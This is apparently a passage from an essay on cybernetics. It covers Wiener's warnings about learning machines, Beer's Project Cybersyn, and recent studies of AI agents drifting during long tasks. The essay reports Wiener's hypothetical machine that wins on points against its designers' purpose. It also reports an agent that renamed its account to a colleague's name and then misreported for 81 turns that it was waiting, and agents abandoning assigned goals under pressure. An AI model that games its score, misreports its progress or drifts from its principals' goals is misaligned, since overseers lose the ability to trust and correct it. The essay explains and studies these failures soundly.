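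They also describe where close matching fails. In a sandpile, grains build up and then slide in avalanches of unpredictable size and timing. A regulator facing disturbances like these can return to its set point only if enough time passes before the next avalanche. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A* published the article in May 2026. The abstract in *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), a notice from the authors' research organisation, JOPRO, is more cautious than the 2025 abstract. It calls the theorem a "potential approach" to developing world models and drops the claim that modern definitions of intelligence are inadequate.

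### The purpose put into the machine

A player who can always force *a* in Ashby's game can force *b* or *c* just as easily. Nothing in the table makes *a* the right outcome, so somebody has to choose which outcome to aim for. If they choose badly, a better player will produce the bad result more reliably.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) applied this concern to machines that learn. He disputed the common belief that a machine could produce only what its makers had put in, and that people could therefore always step in and change what it did. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that scored possible moves by factors such as the pieces gained or lost, then used the record of past games to adjust the weight of each factor. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. The programmer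 had supplied the factors, but he could not foresee the weights or tactics it would arrive at.

Wiener accepts that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but the machine may finish its task before they do. His example is a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. If the wall comes into view 40 metres away, good eyesight and good brakes can't prevent the crash. At half that speed, the car travels 22.5 metres before the driver brakes and about 16 more while braking, so it stops just short of the wall.

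The power to stop a machine is therefore not enough. Wiener writes that "human action is a feedback action", and he returns to the patient with sound muscles who falls because he cannot sense his legs. Someone who can switch a machine off but cannot follow what it is doing has the same problem. If the supervisor of a machine or an AI agent needs ten minutes to notice a fault and intervene, a system that acts once a minute takes ten actions in that time, and one that acts ten times a second takes 6,000.

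Wiener illustrates the danger with several stories that involve different faults. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, because by the time he learns of the unsold stock he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory at any time but did not know that he needed to. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener tells his story soon after the comparison with the patient, but the boy can see the water rising. He lacks the spell to stop it, which makes his case closer to paralysis. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory accident. The fault was in the wish, so better information or a faster response would not have saved the son.

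His most serious example is a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. Enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its designers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. More practice would not expose the mistake, because the designers would be judging the machine by the same score it had learned to maximise, and that score would keep improving. To detect the mistake, they would have to check something other than the score, such as how many of their own cities were left.

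Wiener's best-known conclusion follows from this. If a machine's action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete, they must be certain beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire".

The machine's inner loop is closed, so it can cope with many disturbances its makers did not foresee. People are supposed to form an outer loop by watching what the machine does and changing its goal when the results are bad. If the machine finishes before they can do that, the outer loop is open, and the only human control is the initial instruction. The inner loop will not correct an error in that instruction, and if it works well, the machine will carry out the instruction, error included.

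Speed and irrevocability both matter in Wiener's condition. People can close the outer loop between runs of a machine, as an anti-aircraft crew corrects its aim between shots, provided they survive the first run and can repair the damage. The bottle manufacturer might recover and set a better target the following year, but there would be no second attempt after a nuclear war. When an action is irrevocable, people can still keep the loop closed by making the machine wait for approval before it acts, though they lose some of the speed they wanted it for.

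Wiener does not explain how anyone could be "quite sure" of a purpose. The demand is severe because nothing later will correct a mistake, which is also why compensation needs an accurate model of the plant. His short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* defines a learning system as one that adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to improve its performance by some "criterion of merit". The difficulty enters with the criterion, because nothing in the definition requires it to be a good one. This problem is hard to see in games, where winning is exactly what the players want, but wars and factories have no such complete score.

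The book also asks whether a creator can play a "significant game" against his creature. Wiener reads the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* as games of this kind between God and the Devil, and argues that the contest is real only if God could lose. The inventor of a machine that learns to play games is a creator on a smaller scale, and the checkers program had already beaten its inventor.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote that program, replied to the 1960 article in *Science* a few months later and called his reply a refutation. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have were specified by its programmer or follow from those by the programmer's rules. Wiener had invited this answer by comparing machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. But Wiener's main argument does not depend on machines having a will, since the bottle factory has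 none. If everything a machine does follows from what its programmer specified, the specification has to be right even in the consequences the programmer did not work out.

Wiener adds that the mismatch in speed can also be reversed. Science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life, and a scientist may die before the main consequences of a discovery appear. Scientists therefore cannot rely on seeing the results in time to correct their work. He asks them to keep re-examining whether their work serves the ends they care about and to imagine where it may lead, though he admits they can do this only in part.

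## How the principle moved from machines to institutions

Some of Wiener's friends hoped that the ideas in *Cybernetics* would help people govern societies as well as steer ships. In the last chapter of the 1948 book, Wiener calls these hopes false and explains why.

Wiener thought that societies regulate themselves badly. A body has many loops that hold its temperature and blood chemistry steady, but he found in the body politic an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes". He disputed the belief, held by many Americans, that the free market was such a process because buyers and sellers pursuing their own interests would bring prices to a stable level. His argument drew on the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. Two players often have a definite best line of play, but a larger number will form coalitions, and sooner or later someone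 gains by betraying one, so the game never settles. "There is no homeostasis whatever," he wrote, pointing to booms and slumps and to the succession of dictatorship and revolution.

The booms and slumps are weak evidence for this. By the reasoning in Wiener's own chapter on feedback, a system that keeps swinging may well have a feedback loop with too much gain or delay. Wheat prices, for example, correct how much farmers plant, but a year late. If farmers plant more because last year's price was high, the price collapses when they all harvest, and the next year they plant too little.

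Wiener also admits that few people are as clever and ruthless as the players in the theory, and that small communities regulate themselves quite well. In a village, a man who cheats his neighbours must keep living among them, and their disapproval eventually makes him stop or leave. In a large society, the rich can escape this pressure through privacy, anonymity and the libel laws. People there learn about one another mainly through newspapers, broadcasters and schools, which depend on the wealthy for money and attract those who want power. The feedback that should correct the rich and powerful therefore passes through channels they control. Wiener considers control of the means of communication the most important obstacle to social homeostasis.

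### Why Wiener expected little from social cybernetics

The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. He shared their sense of urgency but declined because of problems with measurement.

A good statistic needs a long run of data gathered under nearly constant conditions, which are seldom found in society. Wiener sees no great use in combining figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process. Suppose there are ten years of quarterly figures, 40 in all, that vary independently around a fixed average. The typical error in estimating that average is about 0.16 of the figures' standard deviation. Forty years of such figures would halve the error. But if an invention shifted the true average by one standard deviation halfway through the forty years, the average over the whole period would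 be about half a standard deviation from the present one, roughly three times the typical error from using only the latest ten years.

People who study a society also change it. Astronomers cannot disturb a star by looking at it, but Wiener doubts that any community his anthropologist friends have studied "will ever be quite the same afterward". Missionaries who first write down a language may record their own mistakes as its rules, and investigating the stock market is likely to upset it.

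For anyone who wants to control a society, and not just study it, the disturbance caused by measuring is a bigger problem than short runs of data. Short runs mainly weaken prediction, which a feedback loop can often do without, but the loop always needs a sound measurement. If a ministry judges nail factories by the weight of their output, the factories may make heavier nails, and the figures will improve while builders still can't find the nails they need.

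Wiener thought that the social sciences could never be good "to more than a very few decimal places", and that they would have to leave much to the narrative methods of historians. He did not conclude that people should give up on them.

### The Macy conferences

The background to the case Bateson and Mead had put to Wiener was a series of meetings that the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored from March 1946 until the early 1950s. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, there were ten of these small conferences, on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". Engineers and mathematicians met psychologists, anthropologists, ecologists and philosophers there. Von Neumann took part in heated debates about how the brain stores memories.

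At the meeting in the autumn of 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth presented an experiment that shows what is needed to apply the mathematics of feedback to a new field. They studied clonus in a cat's muscle, a condition in which a single tap makes the muscle contract again and again. They timed single nerve pulses through each part of the loop from muscle to spinal cord and back, then applied engineers' methods for calculating the hunting of a faulty steering engine. The calculation gave 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rate ranged from 7 to 30 but was usually between 12 and 17.

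The loop was far from linear when they counted nerve impulses, so to get this agreement they used the logarithm of the count, which made it much closer to linear. The two men thought the work too hurried to publish without more experiments, which, Wiener noted, might refute it. Still, they had used measured delays to make a prediction, and it could have been badly wrong. Anthropologists could not test their ideas this way, because a custom has no single pulse whose delay they could measure.

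Britain had a similar group, the Ratio Club, founded in 1949, whose members included Ashby and Alan Turing. Asaro describes it as more interested in building working machines. One member, W. Grey Walter, built small robot "tortoises" that wandered until their batteries ran low and then headed for a light above their charging hutch. The secretary of the Macy conferences, Heinz von Foerster, ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois from 1958 to 1974. Its visitors included Stafford Beer, an Englishman who was applying cybernetics to companies.

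### Stafford Beer and Project Cybersyn

Beer was working in the steel industry when a friend gave him *Cybernetics* in 1950. He wrote to Wiener about how he was using it, and Wiener, who knew little about business, invited him to MIT. In *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, a history of Beer's later work in Chile, Medina (2014) explains the theory of management that Beer developed.

Beer's *viable system model* divides an organisation into five levels, by analogy with the human nervous system. In a manufacturing company, the plants form level 1. Level 2 carries information among them and up to level 3, the director of operations, who keeps them working together. Level 4 plans for the future, and level 5 sets the company's general direction. Managers at each level pass a problem upwards only if they can't solve it in time. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a reason for this arrangement,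 since a head office has far fewer responses than there are things that can go wrong on a factory floor.

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post in Chile's state development agency, asked Beer for advice. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industries faster than it could learn to manage them. By the end of the year it had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other firms. Beer arrived in November and worked with a Chilean team to design the system that became Project Cybersyn.

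Engineers visited the factories and chose about five indicators for each, such as the raw materials and energy it used. They also tracked "social unease", measured by the share of employees absent each day. Beer spoke of control in real time, but each firm telexed its figures to Santiago only once a day. A single mainframe there checked whether they were within their normal range. A hundred factories with five indicators each would produce 500 figures a day. If each figure strayed outside its range by chance one day in twenty, managers would get about 25 false alarms a day. The software therefore used statistical forecasting to estimate whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.

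Under Beer's design, an alert went first to the firm's government-appointed manager. If he did not solve the problem within a set time, the alert went to the committee for his industry, then to the development agency's general managers and finally to its head. Beer called the choice of these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave the factory more independence. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that in practice his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results directly to the agency's control room, without notifying the firms' managers, whom Beer had meant to act first.

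Even so, the data arrived much faster than Chile's earlier economic statistics, which took about six months. Suppose a ministry adjusts its flour orders every month to keep the national stock at a set level, using figures that are six months old. In the shower model, with a delay of six steps, the swings grow if each month's adjustment exceeds 24% of the reported shortage, and near that limit a full swing takes more than two years. With figures three days old and daily adjustments, the limit is 45% a day. An economy is much more complicated than a shower, but this is a sound reason to want faster reports.

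### What Cybersyn achieved

By May 1973 the system covered 26.7% of the nationalised industries, more than a hundred firms. Its best-known part was an operations room with seven chairs facing a ring of screens. The team finished a prototype of the room at the end of 1972, but the government never put it into service. Beer also wanted an economic simulator for testing policies, but it never got past the experimental stage. Its early results were disappointing, and the team blamed out-of-date statistics. The telex network was the only part the government used regularly.

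Cybersyn's telex network proved useful in October 1972, when Chilean truck owners began a national strike meant to halt the economy. According to Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day, reporting which roads were open and where fuel and materials were needed. An energy official told her that it helped the government coordinate some 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking truckers. Medina partly credits the network with the government's survival. This was feedback in Wiener's sense, but the control came from officials reading telexes rather than from the forecasting software.

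Much of this evidence comes from people who worked on the project or for the government, and it doesn't show how the government would have fared with telephones alone. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether the daily monitoring raised factory output.

The system also measured only a small part of the country's economic trouble. Its models tracked materials and finished goods through the factories, but not inflation, black-market hoarding or the foreign credit squeeze. Flores came to believe that Cybersyn could not regulate problems of that size. Beer instead proposed extending cybernetics to distribution and consumption. A second truckers' strike in August 1973 supports Flores's view. The network again showed which trucks were available and which roads were open, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks. As in Ashby's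 game, the government could see the disturbance but had no adequate response.

### How artificial intelligence separated from cybernetics

While Beer was taking cybernetics into management, other researchers were setting up a rival field. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, began planning a study of intelligent machines for the summer of 1956. He named it the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence.

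McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name "artificial intelligence". In *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987), he recalls that he and Claude Shannon had earlier invited papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, a title chosen to suit Shannon's wish for modesty. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so this time he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He gave the other reason in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays about the field. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics, whose "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided", and to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him. Both reasons may be true, though McCarthy was writing some three decades later and admitted that the first account relied on memory alone.

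By analog feedback he meant machines like the steam governor, in which one continuously varying quantity acts on another. The new field worked with symbols. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw brought to Dartmouth a program, the Logic Theory Machine, that searched for proofs in formal logic and had no sensor reading to compare with a set point. Not everyone at the meeting accepted the new name. According to a history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, they discussed "cybernetics" among the alternatives, and Newell and Simon went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, judges that the summer produced no dramatic advances but did distinguish AI from related efforts.

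McCarthy considers the turn to programming the real break. He writes that Wiener, Ashby and von Neumann did not see programming computers, as opposed to building special machines, as the key to intelligence. That is a little unfair to Wiener, whose 1948 book ends with a note on a chess machine that would examine every sequence of moves two or three turns ahead, score the resulting positions and choose the move with the best guaranteed score. AI researchers went on to program symbolic procedures of this kind. But Wiener says the note is "in no sense" the culmination of his argument, whereas such procedures were the main subject for McCarthy's group.

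Money helped AI grow. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Dartmouth project $7,500, half of what the organisers had requested. In the 1960s, much more came from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran a new office for computer science. McCarthy believes that AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists and biologists. Funding may explain how AI outgrew cybernetics, but not the split itself, because McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" several years before ARPA's money arrived.

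AI never separated completely from cybernetics. The only other program with results at Dartmouth was Samuel's checkers player, which Wiener used as his main example of a learning machine. Marvin Minsky, another organiser, told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him, but he credited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, both leading figures in cybernetics. Asaro counts AI among the fields that carried on cybernetic ideas after cybernetics dissolved in the 1970s.

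### The vocabulary returns

In 2025 and 2026, words from cybernetics became common again in writing about AI. Some engineers, such as Nguyen and colleagues in their work on activation steering, use the mathematics as well. Alicea and colleagues borrowed more loosely from Conant and Ashby's theorem. There is also a proposal for an "agent cybernetics".

One can usually tell whether a writer has carried over the mathematics by asking what the loop measures and what result would count against the analysis. The cat experiment passes this test easily. Cybersyn passes in part, because it had defined indicators and forecasts that could fail. However, it never had a working model of how the economy would respond to a decision.

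Policy writers have mostly borrowed the vocabulary of cybernetics. *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), a post from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, presents cybernetics as a framework whose ideas survived in economics, ecology and management. It raises the question of when an intervention dampens instability and when it amplifies it. Control theory studies this question, and for a regulator the answer would depend on how strongly it reacts and how old its information is. The post also dates Wiener's proposal for the new science to 1951, three years after his book was published.

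A follow-up, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Isn't Cybernetics?* (2026), is further from engineering. It discusses a horror film, black holes and two chapters that Wiener's publisher had removed from *The Human Use of Human Beings*. It argues that a cybernetic system will fail unless something new enters it from outside. Engineers might agree that a loop needs outside input, since a thermostat cannot set its own target temperature, but the essay identifies the source as God. It gives no measurable quantity for any of its claims about collapse or stasis.

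Critics also use the vocabulary of cybernetics. In her September 2026 essay *A Government of Agents*, Halpern describes AI platforms that simulate weather, cities and battlefields as copies of the world "cybernetically linked to the real one". She calls the thinking behind them *agentic governance*. It assumes that the planet is always in crisis and too complex for human minds, so people must hand many decisions to automated systems that constantly test and adjust. Halpern asks what happens to scientific and democratic accountability when an inquiry no longer begins with an explicit, refutable hypothesis.

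Her essay contains no control theory, but feedback does work in the way that worries her. Officials with a fast enough loop could keep adjusting a policy, as the anti-aircraft crew corrects its aim, without ever having to explain or defend their view of how the policy works.

### Who chooses the set point

Even a feedback loop that needs no hypothesis needs a set point, which somebody has to choose. The political objection to treating people as signals in a control system is that the technical language hides this choice. It calls a difference from what someone wanted an "error", which makes it sound like a fact about the world.

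Cybersyn, for example, used the absence rate to measure social unease. A worker who stays at home with influenza raises that rate as much as one who stays away in protest. When the rate leaves its normal range, the system reports a problem for managers to correct. The protester may think the problem is the managers or the production target, but the absence rate doesn't include that information. Medina observes that Chile's workers did not behave like just another factor of production, because they could criticise and oppose the state.

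Some of Beer's contemporaries saw the danger. In January 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* called the project Mr Beer's "Big Brother", and critics in Britain thought it too centralised. Beer himself warned that the tools could become instruments of oppression if a government adopted them without the management changes he had planned to go with them. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

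He defended cybernetics as a neutral language for discussing how an organisation works. He thought it should not supply an ideology but could show what an ideology requires in practice. One can extend this defence to answer the objection about set points. Governments set targets for people whether or not anyone draws a diagram, but a diagram at least shows the set point, so a reader can ask who chooses it.

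Beer's own model supports this reply up to a point. When he explained it to Allende and reached level 5, the president said, "at last, the people". But the chart for a state firm put a government-appointed manager at level 5, and that manager decided how much the firm had to produce.

Seeing it did not give the workers any power over the target. Beer wanted them to model their own factories, because there was "no-one better qualified to model a plant". The engineers had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but they often dealt only with the managers, and most workers never learned about the system.

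## How AI agents drift during long tasks, and what corrects them

In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next step, as officials did in Cybersyn after reading the incoming telexes. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the model issues a command through a tool, perhaps one that runs the program's tests. The tool's output is added to the model's *context*, the text it processes before producing a response. The next command depends on that text, and the cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the agent stops.

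### An agent as a feedback loop

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a science of such systems, which they call *agent cybernetics*. In their scheme, the context is the state of the system, the language model is the controller, and the tool's result is the feedback. For an agent that writes software, the plant (the thing being controlled) is the codebase, and the feedback is the list of tests that pass or fail. The authors qualify the common summary of the closed-loop principle, writing that without feedback, disturbances accumulate without bound "unless the plant is intrinsically stable".

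The feedback loop describes the order of an agent's steps better than it describes the mathematics. A thermostat can subtract a reading of 17 °C from a target of 20 °C, but a model told to "repair the login page" has to infer from text, such as error messages, how far the program is from the goal and what would bring it closer. The number of failing tests can serve as a rough error signal, but a sound change to a shared component may break ten tests before it fixes any, and a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Without a numerical error there is no gain to measure, so nobody can calculate a stability limit for an agent as one can for a ship.

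A thermostat's error signal acts directly on the furnace, but a language model receives the result of a failed test as a few more lines in a long text, and its next command may be the same one it would have issued if the test had passed. Wang and colleagues call this *feedback blindness*. They surround the model with software that rejects any edit after a failed test unless it comes with a diagnosis of the failure, though the diagnosis may be wrong.

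Feedback blindness, in which agents fail to act on evidence of an error, seems to be common in runs that fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to label the events in each. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failures, no agent acted on it. The sample contains no successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents miss such evidence in general.

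The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two results in its context showed the mistake.

How well agents recover from mistakes depends partly on the feedback they get from their environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs, both successful and failed, in which people had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Agents repairing software seldom noticed their own mistakes but often recovered, because the environment's responses exposed what they had missed. Agents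 working in a computer terminal noticed more of their mistakes but got less of this feedback and tended to stay stuck.

### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. For an accuracy of p per step, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial in a test of single steps can therefore make the feasible task ten times as long.

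The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant and that the agent never repairs one. Repair makes a large difference. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten mistakes leaves an uncorrected error on only 0.1% of steps, so it completes the 100 steps 90% of the time.

Real agents often do better than the calculation predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of up to twenty dependent tasks that involve calls to other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately, so the calculation predicts a success rate of 35% for a chain of twenty. Its actual success rate was 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final task and the earlier results that later tasks depend on, so harmless mistakes do not count.

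An average can also hide two very different kinds of run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents running a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to the context filling up. This pattern looks more like an occasional error that the agent cannot escape than a steady accumulation of errors.

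It is hard to tell from results on many different tasks whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task. In 2026 he withdrew the idea and concluded that the rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many tasks cannot separate changes within a task from differences between tasks. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 10%. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step. After 50 steps, nearly all the tasks with a 10% risk have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is 1.1%, although the risk per step has not changed in any task.

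### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step equally hard. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter English words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and at first had them answer without written reasoning.

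All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%, so its accuracy on individual turns was falling. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even a wrong one, so carrying old mistakes forward did not cause the decline.

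One possible cause was the growing length of the context. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too made more mistakes when some were wrong. The likely reason is that language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

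In control terms this is positive feedback, because errors in the record raise the rate of new ones. The error rate does not necessarily keep rising, however. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns after a clean record, and each percentage point of errors in the record adds half a point to that rate. The rate then settles at 2%. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the rate settles at 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a model that is very accurate on a single step can become much less accurate without any large fault.

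Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning before each answer did not remove the effect. Qwen3's "thinking" models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not show it. At turn 100, they were as accurate after an entirely wrong record as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training taught the models to complete tasks rather than continue a text. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

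Thinking also let models take many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V3, answering without thinking, failed beyond six numbers. If errors were independent and GPT-5 corrected none of them, it would have to get about 99.99% of individual additions right to achieve this result.

Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their performance then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

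A Gemma3 model lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and the improvement grew as they kept fewer turns. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the latest total from its past. In most tasks, though, deleting the oldest text would delete the instructions.

The running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of the failures on a set of research questions, 33% in simulated shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These judgements are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its record or may be facing the same difficulty again. The same doubt applies to Rahman and colleagues' finding that a step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after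 a wrong step as after a correct one.

### When the goal itself slips

An agent can stop pursuing its assigned goal even if it makes no calculation errors. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this *goal drift* by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agents then received news articles and stakeholder emails in favour of higher profits, but none that ordered them to change their goal.

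The drift score compares how the agent invests with and without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, all four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and the pressure was for profit, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when these were reversed. A prompt that described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly in every case.

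A stronger prompt was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In another version of the experiment, agents pursued profit for a set number of quarters as a means to the environmental goal, then had to return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 quarters, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Agents were worse at selling the polluting stocks they already held than at choosing new stocks.

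Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the goal was far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of behaviour in their record, much as the models in the adding task did. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and they call this evidence only suggestive.

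*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models released in 2025. This time the goal was profit and the pressure was environmental. The newer models kept to their goal for all 30 quarters with almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters and had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited record also contained 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. The others put new money into the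 right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

A model's own record can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. Precise instructions also helped some models. GPT-5-mini had trouble recovering from inherited drift unless the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

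Agents recovered much better in a simulated hospital emergency department, where they ranked patients. Their assigned goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to put the sickest first. A drift score of zero therefore meant that the agent kept favouring the insured, whatever the consequences for other patients. Goal drift measures departure from the set point, which in this case was a goal that many people would prefer an agent not to follow.

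### Whether old errors fade or stay

These results seem to conflict with *Drift No More*, in which drift levelled off. In one of its two tasks, a model rewrote the same passage for eight turns under fixed rules on length, tone and layout, while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, models played customers with a set goal, such as exchanging a purchase. *Drift No More* measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1 and fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next.

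Rewriting the fitted line in the form of the report's earlier error model gives an *a* of about −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, so almost none of one turn's divergence carries over to the next. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, *a* is −0.43, and the old divergence still dies out within a few turns. The paper interprets this as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But *a* would also be near zero if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, with nothing pulling it back. That is plausible when the model writes a new answer to the same rules every turn.

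In a portfolio, by contrast, polluting stocks that an agent buys in quarter 10 are still there in quarter 30 unless it sells them, so *a* is 1 for the holdings. A mistake in a running total also carries over in full, and self-conditioning can add new mistakes. The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because errors fade in one kind of task and stay in the other. This difference may also help explain why agents recovered so well in the hospital simulation, where a patient's misplacement in the queue stopped mattering once that patient left, though Menon and colleagues suspect the main reason was the simpler choice of actions.

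Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether an error persists. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, working without written reasoning, processed one record per step and numbered its answers. Without interference, it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one number in its record to make it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When every message was preceded by a line stating the correct number, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

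This difference affects what a reminder can do. In *Drift No More*, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%, and a separate model's ratings of their replies rose by 16% to 27%. The fitted lines are weaker evidence that reminders help. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level of drift rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. For the 8B model, *a* became −1.44, which taken literally means swings that grow by 44% every turn. The conversations are too short to estimate these values reliably.

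Where errors persist, a reminder of the goal may not be enough. Several of the models Menon tested identified the right goal but still kept the wrong stocks. When Serval repeated the rules before every step, the model made early mistakes in recognising records it had already seen, though Serval tried this in only a few runs. Giving the model the correct count worked. Repeating the rules only restates the set point, but correcting drift also requires a measurement of the current state, which the count provided.

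Even a correct measurement may have to be repeated. Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, which made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When Serval also stated the correct count at every step, the count never went wrong. Stating it only once, after the first error, was unreliable. Of the 15 runs corrected this way, four stayed right to the end, four went wrong again later, and five never recovered. Serval's own software already had the correct count, but an agent at work would need an independent source for it.

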